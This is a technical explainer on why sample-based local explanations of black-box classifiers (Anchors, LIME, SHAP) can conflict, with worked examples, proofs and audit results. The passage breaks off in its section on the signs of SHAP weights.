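# Why feature-based explanations of single decisions by black-box classifiers can contradict one another

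## What a local explanation claims, and when two of them conflict

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "accept" or "reject" for a loan application, or "mammal" or "bird" for an animal. Many machine-learned classifiers are too complicated for anyone to follow. A local explanation of a single decision by such a classifier states which properties of the input led to the class. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, point out that legislators now want people affected by automated decisions to receive such explanations.

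Most methods explain one input at a time. Two explanations may each look right for its own input and still contradict each other about another input that nobody has examined.

### Classifiers, instances and black boxes

These classifiers take tabular input. Each column is a *feature*, such as age or salary, with a finite list of possible values. Continuous quantities fit this format if they are divided into ranges, and text fits if each word's presence or absence is a feature. An *instance* has one value for every feature, and the *feature space* is the set of all possible instances, including combinations that never occur in reality. A classifier is a function κ that maps each instance *x* in the feature space to exactly one class κ(*x*) from a set of at least two. With *n* yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ instances, so thirty such features give more than a billion.

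*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses a classifier that decides college admission from four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam, is applying for the first time, has a high grade average, and has work experience. It admits applicants who passed the exam and who also meet at least one of three conditions: they have applied before, have a high grade average, or have work experience. The four features allow only sixteen instances, so a reader can check the rule against all of them.

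A *black box* is a classifier whose users can submit an instance and see the class it returns, but not how it reached that result. Deep neural networks are black boxes in practice, even to people who have all their parameters. Amgoud (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers*, compares two approaches to explaining a model's decisions. Retracing the model's internal steps gives explanations that are certain, but is not feasible for black boxes. Looking for correlations between inputs and outputs is feasible for any model, but the resulting explanations are only plausible.

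### Sets of values and weights

One form of explanation is a set of feature values that is said to suffice for the class. Greg, an applicant in Darwiche and Hirth's example, passed the exam, has applied before, has work experience and does not have high grades. The classifier admits him. "Passed the exam and has applied before" is a *sufficient reason* for this decision: every instance with those two values is admitted, whatever its grades and work history. "Passed the exam and has work experience" is another. In general, a set *E* of feature values of an instance *x* is a sufficient reason if every instance in the feature space that contains *E* has the class κ(*x*). Such sets are also called abductive explanations (*Logic for Explainable AI*, 2023). Some authors, including Darwiche and Hirth, use "sufficient reason" only for sets with no superfluous values. What follows holds with or without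 that restriction.

The definition is hard to apply to a black box. With thirty yes-or-no features, confirming that two values suffice would require querying all 2²⁸ instances that share them, about 268 million. Practical methods query only a sample of these instances, which causes the conflicts.

The best-known method of this form is Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). It starts from an empty rule and adds conditions that the instance meets. For each candidate rule, it draws inputs that satisfy the rule, queries the classifier on them, and estimates the rule's precision, which is how often the class stays the same. Among the rules whose precision very probably reaches a threshold (95 per cent in the paper's experiments), it looks for the one that applies to the most inputs. An anchor is therefore a sufficient reason that allows some exceptions. For a classifier of film reviews,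 the method explained a positive prediction on "This movie is not bad" by the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

The other form gives every feature a number, called an *attribution weight*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these weights as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the features. When a model predicts flu, for instance, sneezing and headache may get positive weights, and the absence of fatigue a negative one.

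LIME, presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes altered copies of the instance, often thousands, and queries the classifier on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs, in which copies closer to the instance count for more. The model's coefficients are the weights. At best, the model fits well near the instance, and *Why Should I Trust You?* states that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

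*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the instance's feature values one at a time, and records how much each value changes the expected prediction. A feature's weight is its average effect over all possible orders. If *f*(*x*) is the model's numerical output, such as the probability of a class, and φ₀ is the average prediction, the weights φ₁, …, φₙ satisfy *f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ. Computing the weights exactly is slow, so programs usually estimate them by sampling.

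A sufficient reason covers a region of the feature space, namely all instances that contain its values, and implies a prediction for each of them. Attribution weights divide up a single prediction and don't define a region. Ribeiro and colleagues gave this as a motive for Anchors, because a reader who sees "not" with a positive weight in one film review cannot tell whether it will have a positive weight in the next. The definition of conflict that follows therefore applies to sets of values but not, as it stands, to weights.

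### Compatible reasons, conflicts and coherence

Two sets of feature values are *compatible* if they don't assign different values to the same feature. Combining them and choosing any values for the remaining features then gives an instance that satisfies both. Two reasons are in *conflict* if they are compatible but explain different classes.

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, illustrate such a conflict with a bank's loan decisions. The explanation for accepting one applicant is "age at most 45", and the explanation for rejecting another is "salary at most 50K". A 30-year-old customer who earns 40K meets both conditions, so the first explanation implies that this customer should get the loan and the second implies the opposite.

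Suppose the accepted applicant is 40 and earns 80K, and the rejected one is 60 and earns 30K. Neither is a counterexample to the other's explanation, so checking both explanations against both applicants would reveal nothing wrong. The problem lies with a third customer, of whom there is no record. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier also object to cases where the same values explain both classes, or where one explanation contains the other. Those cases are easier to catch because one of the two explained instances is itself a counterexample.

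A method has *coherence* if no two of the explanations it produces conflict. An *explainer* is a function that takes a classifier, a sample of instances with known classes and one instance *x* from the sample, and returns a set of explanations of κ(*x*). An explainer is coherent if, for any two sampled instances *x* and *x*′ with κ(*x*) ≠ κ(*x*′), every explanation *E* of *x* and every explanation *E*′ of *x*′ differ on the value of at least one feature. Coherence is therefore a property of the whole collection of explanations, not of any single one.

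The definition is strict because it ranges over the entire feature space. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui use a list of 101 zoo animals, in which "gives milk" explains why an antelope is classified as a mammal and "has feathers" explains why a crow is classified as a bird. No animal on the list has both properties, but the two reasons still conflict because the feature space contains an instance that does, and the classifier must assign it a single class.

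In a more ordinary case, involving film reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues report that "not" and "good" together virtually guarantee a negative verdict, in addition to the rule about "not" and "bad". If the rules test only for the presence of words, as their paper describes them, both apply to "the plot is not good, but the acting is not bad".

### What a conflict proves

Reasons that hold over the whole feature space never conflict. Amgoud states this result in her 2021 lecture, and Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui include it in their list of theorems. To prove it, suppose that *E* guarantees class *c*, *E*′ guarantees a different class *c*′, and the two are compatible. Then some instance *z* contains both, so κ(*z*) = *c* and κ(*z*) = *c*′. But κ gives each instance only one class, so *E* and *E*′ cannot be compatible.

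The admission classifier illustrates the theorem. It has three shortest reasons for admission, each of which combines a passed exam with one further merit: an earlier application, high grades or work experience. It has two shortest reasons for rejection, a failed exam or the lack of all three merits. Pairing each reason for admission with each reason for rejection gives six pairs. The three pairs that include the failed exam conflict on the exam result, and the other three conflict on the merit in the reason for admission.

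The theorem implies that if two reasons conflict, at least one of them is false of the classifier. This follows without querying the classifier on the instance they share, but finding out which one is false requires that query. If the bank's model accepts the 30-year-old customer who earns 40K, a salary of at most 50K does not suffice for rejection. If it rejects this customer, an age of at most 45 does not suffice for acceptance. If it chooses a third class, such as "refer to an officer", both explanations are false.

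Anchors allow exceptions, so two anchors with a precision of 95 per cent can conflict and still both be accurate as statements of frequency. The conflict shows only that at least one of them is not a guarantee. Every input that satisfies both rules is an exception to at least one of them, which limits the overlap. If both rules reach a precision τ over the same distribution of inputs, and apply to shares *p* and *q* of it, then the share that satisfies both is at most (1 − τ)(*p* + *q*). For two rules that each apply to a tenth of the inputs, with τ at 0.95, that is one input in a hundred. Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw such conflicts and thought them unlikely, partly because of the precision guarantee. They proposed alerting the user and perhaps raising the threshold. However, the bound on the overlap gives no information about inputs that the distribution hardly ever yields.

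The converse of the theorem does not hold, because explanations that do not conflict can still all be false. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui give an example with two features, where the class is 1 if the features differ and 0 if they are equal. If the sample contains only the two instances whose first feature is 0, an explainer that sees only the sample can explain class 0 by "the second feature is 0" and class 1 by "the second feature is 1".

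| First feature | Second feature | In the sample | True class | Class according to the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

The two explanations cannot conflict, since no instance has two values for its second feature. But both are false, because each fails on half the instances it applies to. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier describe coherence as "correctness of explanations", which is too strong, since coherence removes only one kind of evidence that something is wrong.

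Coherent reasons are all truly sufficient if two further conditions hold: each reason occurs in some instance of its class, and every instance in the feature space contains at least one reason for its own class. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) prove this in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* for reasons that explain a class as a whole. Suppose a reason for class *c* occurred in an instance of another class *c*′. That instance would also contain a reason for *c*′, so the two reasons would be compatible, and coherence would be broken. In the table, the last two rows have no reason for their own class, so the error goes unnoticed. An explainer that works from a sample can cover only the instances in that sample. The same argument then shows that its coherent explanations have no counterexample within the sample, but it doesn't rule out counterexamples elsewhere.

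### Agreement and stability are different properties

People also say that explanations contradict each other when two methods give different accounts of one decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees described disagreement as different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. One recalled a loan denial in which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

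Disagreement of this kind arises when several methods explain the same instance differently, whereas coherence concerns explanations of several instances and can fail with a single method. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to differences in what the methods compute, such as what they substitute for a feature they treat as absent, so the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed. Two methods can give different sufficient reasons for the same decision and both be right. One might explain Greg's admission by the exam and his earlier application, and the other by the exam and his work experience.

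Two methods can agree with each other and still give conflicting explanations. If both returned "age at most 45" for the accepted applicant and "salary at most 50K" for the rejected one, they would agree completely and make the same mistake. *XALIGN* (2026), a study of a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between SHAP and LIME as evidence that a finding is not an artefact of one technique, but adds that agreement does not prove the learned relationship correct.

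An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees) on census data, froze it, and then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a coarse age range. The weight given to age changed by more than the method's run-to-run noise in all six planned conditions for KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, and in two of the six for LIME. Depending on the condition, 45 to 94 per cent of the 120 people tested had a large change in their SHAP weights although their predicted class stayed the same.

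Such instability is a defect if one wants to read the weights as facts about age, but it is independent of coherence. Suppose an applicant resembles Greg in everything except for having high grades. An explainer could justify Greg's admission by the exam and his earlier application, and this applicant's by the exam and high grades. The explanation changes with one feature, yet both reasons are true and cannot conflict. Conversely, explanations can be stable and still conflict, as in the loan example. An explainer might give every applicant near the accepted one the same reason, and every applicant near the rejected one the same reason. The two applicants are twenty years and 50K apart, so a test that compares only neighbours would never compare their explanations.

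## Why explanations computed from a sample conflict, and how often

An explainer that returned only sufficient reasons would be coherent, because sufficient reasons never conflict. But for most black boxes, computing them takes too long. Practical methods therefore test candidate reasons on a sample, and some that pass are not actually sufficient.

### The cost of checking a reason

A proposed reason can be refuted with a single counterexample, an instance that has the reason's feature values but belongs to another class. Confirming the reason requires ruling out every possible counterexample. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui note that this test is co-NP-complete when it covers the whole feature space. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, in this case the counterexample. No known algorithm solves them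 in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

This is true even for people who know the classifier's formula. People who can only query the classifier have to try every instance that contains the proposed values, because any instance they skip could be the exception.

Tolerating a few exceptions doesn't make the problem easier. According to *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024), finding the set of at most *k* values with the smallest error is NP^PP-hard, even when the classifier is available as a Boolean circuit. The class NP^PP contains co-NP and many counting problems. The task is still NP-hard for a binary decision tree, which people can read.

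The same test is easy on a sample. It checks whether any sampled instance of another class contains the proposed values. If the sample has *m* instances with *n* features each, this takes O(*mn*) time, which means that the time grows at most in proportion to *m* times *n*. To find a minimal reason, one starts with all the values of the explained instance and tries deleting them one at a time, keeping each deletion if no sampled counterexample appears. This requires *n* tests, so the total time is O(*mn*²). *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) gives both bounds.

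Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, reduced the time needed to find a minimal reason to O(*mn*). For each sampled instance of another class, their algorithm counts the features in the current set on which that instance differs from the explained one. Deleting a feature lowers some of these counts by one. If a count reaches zero, the remaining features no longer exclude that instance, so the algorithm puts the feature back and restores the counts. It processes each entry of the table at most twice. Writing out the table already takes O(*mn*) time, so no faster method is possible in general.

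A minimal reason need not be the shortest one, because deleting the values in another order can lead to a smaller set. Marques-Silva and his co-authors proved that deciding whether a sample-based reason with at most *k* values exists is NP-complete. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) starts from the same contrast between finding one reason and finding a smallest one. In practice, the two tasks can take similar amounts of time. The 2025 experiments used 30 datasets with up to 250 features and, in the largest case, over a million instances. Finding a minimal reason took at most 71 seconds on average, and finding a smallest one took at most 67. These times exclude a preparatory step that removes redundant counterexamples, which took more than eight hours on the slowest dataset. The O(*mn*) algorithm does not need that step.

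### How false reasons pass the test

A set of values passes the test on a sample if the sample contains no counterexample. Every sufficient reason passes, because it has no counterexample anywhere. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier prove that every sufficient reason also contains a minimal sample-based reason, which can be found by deleting values until any further deletion would admit a counterexample from the sample. The result is often shorter than any sufficient reason. With yes-or-no features, each deleted value doubles the number of instances the explanation covers, and nobody has checked most of the added instances.

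A rough calculation shows how many false reasons can appear sufficient in a sample. If a classifier has thirty yes-or-no features but its output depends only on the first, the only minimal sufficient reason for any decision is the value of that feature. In a random sample of 1,000 instances, about 500 belong to the opposite class from the one being explained. A random instance shares any given six of the explained instance's other 29 values with probability 1/64, so the probability that none of the 500 shares all six is (63/64)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.04 per cent. But there are 475,020 ways to choose six values out of 29, so about 180 of these sets appear sufficient by luck, even though the classifier ignores every feature in them.

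These lucky sets produce many conflicts. Two lucky sets from random instances of different classes are compatible about half the time, because sets of six out of 29 features rarely overlap much. Each lucky set also conflicts with the true reason for the opposite class. That reason mentions only the first feature, which the lucky set leaves out, so the two cannot assign different values to any feature.

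The sample in this calculation has 1,000 instances out of more than a billion. A larger sample rules out the sets of six values that qualify by chance, but longer sets then qualify by chance instead. A given set of ten values, for example, occurs in only one random instance in 1,024, and there are about 20 million ways to choose ten values out of 29.

### The hiking table

Amgoud's 2021 lecture used an example small enough to check by hand. A model predicts whether a person will go hiking. Its four yes-or-no features are whether the person is on vacation and whether there is a concert, a meeting or an exhibition to attend. The sample contains seven people.

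| Person | Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no | no hike |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | hike |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | no hike |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | hike |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no hike |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | no hike |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | yes | hike |

The model predicts that person 1, who is not on vacation, will not hike. All three hikers (2, 4 and 7) are on vacation, so "no vacation" is a sample-based reason not to hike. The model predicts that person 2, who has no meeting, will hike. All four people who stay at home have a meeting, so "no meeting" is a sample-based reason to hike.

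Neither reason has a counterexample among the seven people in the table. But the two reasons conflict for anyone who is neither on vacation nor in a meeting, because "no vacation" implies that this person stays at home, while "no meeting" implies a hike. The feature space contains four such people, one for each combination of concert and exhibition, none of whom is in the table.

The table yields three more minimal reasons. "Meeting" and "concert but no exhibition" are reasons not to hike, and "vacation" is a reason to hike. Pairing each of the three reasons not to hike with each of the two reasons to hike gives six pairs, four of which conflict. Each of the five reasons conflicts with at least one other.

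Most of this trouble arises because everyone in the sample who is on vacation has no meeting, and everyone else has one. The model would make the same predictions for these seven people whether it used vacations, meetings or both. An explainer that uses only the sample therefore has no basis for choosing between the two features, and if it returns all minimal reasons, it returns some based on vacations and others based on meetings.

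Amgoud then adds an eighth person, who is on vacation, has a concert to attend, and has neither a meeting nor an exhibition. The model predicts that this person will hike, which is a counterexample to "concert but no exhibition" as a reason not to hike. Only person 5 in the first seven rows had that combination, so the reason was based on a single case. In *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, Amgoud (2021) concludes more generally that an explanation computed from part of the feature space may stop being valid when new instances arrive.

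The eighth row does not resolve the conflict between "no vacation" and "no meeting". The sample now contains all eight possible people for whom exactly one of vacation and meeting is true. The eight people still missing have both or neither, and for each of them, one surviving reason implies a hike and another implies no hike. More data like the sample cannot resolve the conflict. Resolving it requires querying the model about people with both or neither, and every such query will refute at least one of the four surviving reasons.

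Sometimes a refuted reason can be repaired by adding feature values to it. In an example by Marques-Silva and colleagues, again with four yes-or-no features and a sample of seven instances, both "the first feature is 1" and "the second and fourth features are 1" pass as reasons for class 1. Once all sixteen instances are known, the second reason still holds, but the first needs an extra value, "the second feature is 1", because the classifier assigns class 0 to several instances whose first feature is 1. The paper calls sample-based reasons "optimistic" because a larger sample can require adding values to them but never removing any.

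### Milk and feathers

The zoo dataset, a standard dataset for testing classifiers, describes 101 animals by sixteen features, such as hair, eggs, teeth, tail and number of legs. Each animal belongs to one of seven classes: mammal, bird, reptile, fish, amphibian, bug or invertebrate. Even if every feature had only two values, there would be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations, and the 101 animals would cover less than 0.2 per cent of them.

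Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui assume a black box that classifies all 101 animals correctly. It therefore classifies every animal in the sample that gives milk as a mammal and every one with feathers as a bird, so the conflicting reasons "gives milk" and "has feathers" both pass the test.

No real animal both gives milk and has feathers, but a classifier will still assign a class to an imaginary one that does. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives a small boosted-tree model for this dataset. A boosted-tree model adds up scores from many small decision trees and picks the class with the highest total. This one has just one tree per class, and each tree tests one feature. Milk gives "mammal" a score of 0.3615, feathers give "bird" 0.2853, and no other class can score more than 0.1946, so the model classifies an animal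 with both features as a mammal.

This model therefore classifies an animal that gives milk and has feathers as a mammal. "Gives milk" is a sufficient reason for "mammal", but "has feathers" is not sufficient for "bird" unless "gives no milk" is added. A different model could agree with this one on all 101 animals and still classify the feathered milk-giver as a bird. "Has feathers" might then be sufficient for "bird", and "gives milk" would no longer be sufficient for "mammal".

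### How many reasons escape conflict

Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier measured how common conflicts are on five datasets. Three (adult, lending and recidivism) come from the original Anchors experiments, and the other two concern diabetes and Titanic passengers. For each dataset, they built the whole feature space, shuffled its instances and kept a percentage of them as the sample. They then computed all the minimal sample-based reasons and counted those that conflicted with no other. The table gives this count as a percentage of all minimal reasons.

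| Share of feature space sampled (%) | Recidivism | Adult | Lending | Diabetes | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 37.5 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 3.48 |
| 62.5 | 0.39 | 2.21 | 3.98 | 4.12 | 8.14 |
| 75 | 2.84 | 7.78 | 13.76 | 13.18 | 16.39 |
| 87.5 | 16.03 | 27.36 | 41.51 | 37.60 | 32.63 |
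| 93.75 | 38.96 | 50.48 | 66.66 | 60.36 | 50.74 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With half of the feature space sampled, between 0.04 and 3.48 per cent of the reasons are free of conflict. With 93.75 per cent sampled, only 38.96 to 66.66 per cent are. Real samples are far smaller than any in the table. With thirty yes-or-no features, sampling half of the space would require over 500 million instances.

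The percentages are so low, even for very large samples, because a sample often misses at least one of the instances that contain a given reason. If the sample includes them all, the reason is certain to avoid conflict, because any competing reason would have a counterexample in the sample. Suppose a reason covers eight instances, including the one it explains. If each of the other seven has an even chance of being in the sample, all seven are included in fewer than one case in a hundred. If each has a 93.75 per cent chance, all seven are included in about 64 per cent of cases. This is only a rough model, since some reasons avoid conflict in other ways and reasons cover regions of different sizes, but it gives figures of the right order of magnitude.

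The measurement has several limits. The researchers could build a whole feature space only if it was small, so they shortened the adult and recidivism datasets. They also sampled uniformly from all combinations of values, including those that never occur. Real data cluster in a small part of the feature space, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not entirely reflect problems with such data. The table also counts all minimal reasons, whereas a method that gives users one reason per decision produces far fewer explanations, with fewer opportunities for conflict.

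The most serious limitation is that a true reason can conflict with a false one, so the share of reasons without conflicts doesn't measure the share that are true. The paper treats the absence of conflict as a sign that a reason is correct, and concludes that probing a small part of the feature space is very unlikely to produce correct explanations. For the classifier that depends on one feature, the true reason conflicts with every lucky set for the opposite class, so the count would exclude it. In the boosted-tree model, "gives milk" is true and conflicts with "has feathers". False reasons can also be free of conflict, as in the two-feature example from the previous section, where every explanation was false but none conflicted with any other. The share of true reasons could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests. The table does show that an explainer which returns all minimal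 sample-based reasons will almost never be coherent.

### Audits against the whole feature space

A more direct way to find false reasons is to compare each explanation with the classifier. Several groups did this between 2019 and 2022, mostly for Anchors and LIME. They chose classifiers they could translate into logical formulas, so a solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints) could check the whole feature space for counterexamples without listing every instance.

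Anchors doesn't guarantee that its rules have no exceptions. In the formal statement given by *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version of the method, the precision of the chosen rule must reach the threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule can therefore have the exceptions that τ permits, with a small risk that it has more. The risk remains because nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary classifier and distribution, as *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, explains.

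Ignatiev and colleagues measured how often the explanations hold without exception. They trained boosted trees, with 50 trees per class, on five datasets covering incomes in census data (adult), bad loans (lending), reoffending by released prisoners (recidivism), risk scores of criminal defendants (compas) and credit risks (german). For every distinct instance, they computed one explanation with Anchors and another with LIME. For each explanation, they then used a solver to search for an instance that had the feature values in the explanation but received a different class.

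| Dataset | Instances | Anchors: explanations with a counterexample (%) | LIME: explanations with a counterexample (%) | Mean length, Anchors | Mean length, minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5 | 61.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4 | 94.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4 | 71.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7 | 85.3 | 2.2 | 9.0 |

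The last two columns support the account of how false reasons arise. On the german dataset, explanations from Anchors have about two values on average, while the sufficient reasons the solver replaced them with have nine. On the lending dataset, one or two values usually suffice, and Anchors nearly always finds them. LIME's failures have a different cause. The researchers set LIME's number of features to match a known sufficient reason for the same instance, so its explanations usually had enough values, but the wrong ones.

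This audit counts an explanation as false if it has a single counterexample, however unusual. The 99.7 per cent figure for the german dataset therefore shows that users who take an anchor as a guarantee will almost always be mistaken on that dataset. The rules may still be right for most of the inputs they cover, and Anchors may still have met its target of 95 per cent precision.

Some of the counterexamples are ordinary cases. For the small zoo model, Anchors explained the classification of a pit viper as a reptile by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad, which is on the list of 101 animals, also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The solver produced a sufficient reason with six feature values: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

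Other counterexamples describe things that cannot exist, such as an unmarried husband. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) measured how much these impossible cases affect explanations. They made 62 datasets from 24 public ones by dividing numerical features into four, five or six ranges. For each dataset, they trained decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees and small neural networks with binary weights, and extracted rules that hold throughout the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They checked the explanations against all combinations of feature values, then against only those that obey the rules.

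Anchors' explanations were correct in 24 per cent of cases for decision lists, 14 per cent for boosted trees and 7 per cent for the neural networks when checked against all combinations. These rates rose to 74, 73 and 70 per cent when the explanations were checked only against combinations that obey the rules. LIME's rates rose from 6–38 per cent to 31–61 per cent, depending on the type of model. SHAP had the highest rates, which rose from 49–73 per cent to 92–95 per cent. But SHAP gives a weight to every feature, and the researchers treated all the features whose weights favoured the decision as its explanation. Such sets are long, which makes them more likely to suffice. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained superfluous values.

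The two sets of figures are best read as a range, because the lower ones include counterexamples that nobody will meet in practice, while the higher ones may leave out some that people will meet. The extracted rules used to exclude counterexamples have exceptions. On data held back from training, each rule was right about 99 per cent of the time on average, but a typical dataset had nearly 2,000 rules, and an input was excluded if it broke any one of them. Even by the higher figures, more than a quarter of Anchors' explanations have a counterexample that no rule excludes.

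Yu and colleagues add that the low figures confirm earlier findings, including those in Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020). Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier credit Narodytska and colleagues (2019) with helping to show that explanations from Anchors and LIME can be inconsistent across the feature space.

These audits required explanations to hold without exception, a stricter standard than Anchors sets. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested the precision of anchors. The classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s, and the precision threshold for Anchors was 0.95. The researchers used a statistical model of the dataset to generate new images that satisfied each anchor, and counted how often the classifier's answer stayed the same. For the anchors they examined, the result was much lower than 0.95. Precision depends on the distribution of inputs, so a rule can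 reach the threshold on the altered copies that an explanation method generates and miss it on more realistic images. To interpret a stated precision, users therefore need to know which inputs it refers to.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Audits with a solver need access to the classifier's internal structure. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposed two measures that an auditor can estimate for a true black box from a list of inputs with their classes and explanations. Both measures assume a distribution μ of the inputs that occur in practice.

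The *consistency* of an explanation is the probability that an input with the same explanation also receives the same class. If a classifier of landscapes labels one picture "savannah" because it contains a zebra, other pictures with the explanation "contains a zebra" should also get the label "savannah". The *sufficiency* of an explanation is the probability that an input it applies to receives the same class, whatever the input's own explanation. A picture with a zebra should get the label "savannah" even if the method explains that label by the presence of a baobab tree. For Anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a score for the method as a whole.

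Consistency in this sense is much weaker than coherence. In the loan example, if "age at most 45" accompanied only acceptances and "salary at most 50K" only rejections, consistency would be perfect even though the two explanations conflict. Sufficiency is closer to coherence, because customers to whom both explanations apply lower the score of at least one of them. But only conflicts at inputs with some probability under μ affect sufficiency, so a conflict over a feathered animal that gives milk would not.

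The two measures differ for a record from the adult dataset that describes a 38-year-old who works in farming or fishing and whose predicted income is at most $50,000. With a precision threshold of 0.5, Anchors gave an explanation that applied to 7,438 records in the test data. The classifier made the same prediction for 7,049 of these, so the sufficiency was 0.95. Anchors gave the same explanation for 2,364 records, all with the same prediction, so the consistency was 1. The 389 records with a different prediction had all received other explanations, so they didn't affect consistency. Raising the threshold to 0.95 led to a narrower explanation that applied to 1,690 records. The prediction differed for 35 of these, so the sufficiency was 0.98.

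The scores are harder to interpret for whole methods. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to tell positive from negative film reviews, and compared several ways of highlighting the words that explain its classifications. Anchors scored 0.54 for consistency and 0.61 for sufficiency. Always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48, and highlighting the word with the largest coefficient scored 0.69 and 0.71. But the estimator needs at least two inputs with the same explanation to score it, and counts an explanation with only one input as a complete failure. Highlighting every word of a review is perfectly consistent and sufficient by definition, but it scored 0 on both measures because no two reviews were the same. The low scores for Anchors therefore reflect both false explanations and rare ones.

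The scores also change with the population. When the researchers split the adult dataset into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in one group (0.93) and SHAP in the other (0.89). They advise against using an explanation method without first checking it on the population it is meant for.

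## When explanations are weights: LIME and SHAP

Auditing LIME and SHAP first required turning each list of weights into a set of feature values. Two lists of weights can differ in many ways without contradicting each other, so applying coherence to them directly requires another criterion for conflict. The obvious candidate is a change of sign, where the same feature value counts towards a class in one explanation and against it in another. Such changes occur even with a two-feature classifier.

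### How LIME and SHAP compute their weights

Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME's explanation of an instance *x* as the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the black box's numerical output and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. In their experiments, *g* is linear and Ω limits how many features can have a weight other than zero. The first term measures how badly *g* fits *f* near *x*:

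L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with πₓ(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).

The sum runs over altered copies *z* of the instance *x*. For each copy, the list *z*′ records with ones and zeros which parts of the instance it keeps. D is a distance, and σ controls how quickly copies lose influence as they get further from *x*. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance.

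SHAP's weight for feature *i* is

φᵢ(*x*) = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not contain *i*. The term *v*(S) is the expected output when the features in S have the values they have in *x* and the others vary at random. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

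Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights are the only ones with three properties. They add up to the prediction minus a constant, they are zero for missing features, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's weight does not fall. A regression like LIME's also produces these weights if each copy that keeps *s* of the *n* values counts (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *s*) · *s* · (*n* − *s*)] times, where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features. This expression is infinite when *s* is 0 or *n*, which forces the fitted model to match both the average prediction and the prediction for *x*. LIME's usual πₓ does not force these matches.

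### One feature value, two signs

The two-feature classifier from the first section computes exclusive-or, returning 1 if its features differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose all four instances are equally likely, so the average output is 0.5. At the instance (0, 1), the output is 1, so the two SHAP weights must add up to 0.5.

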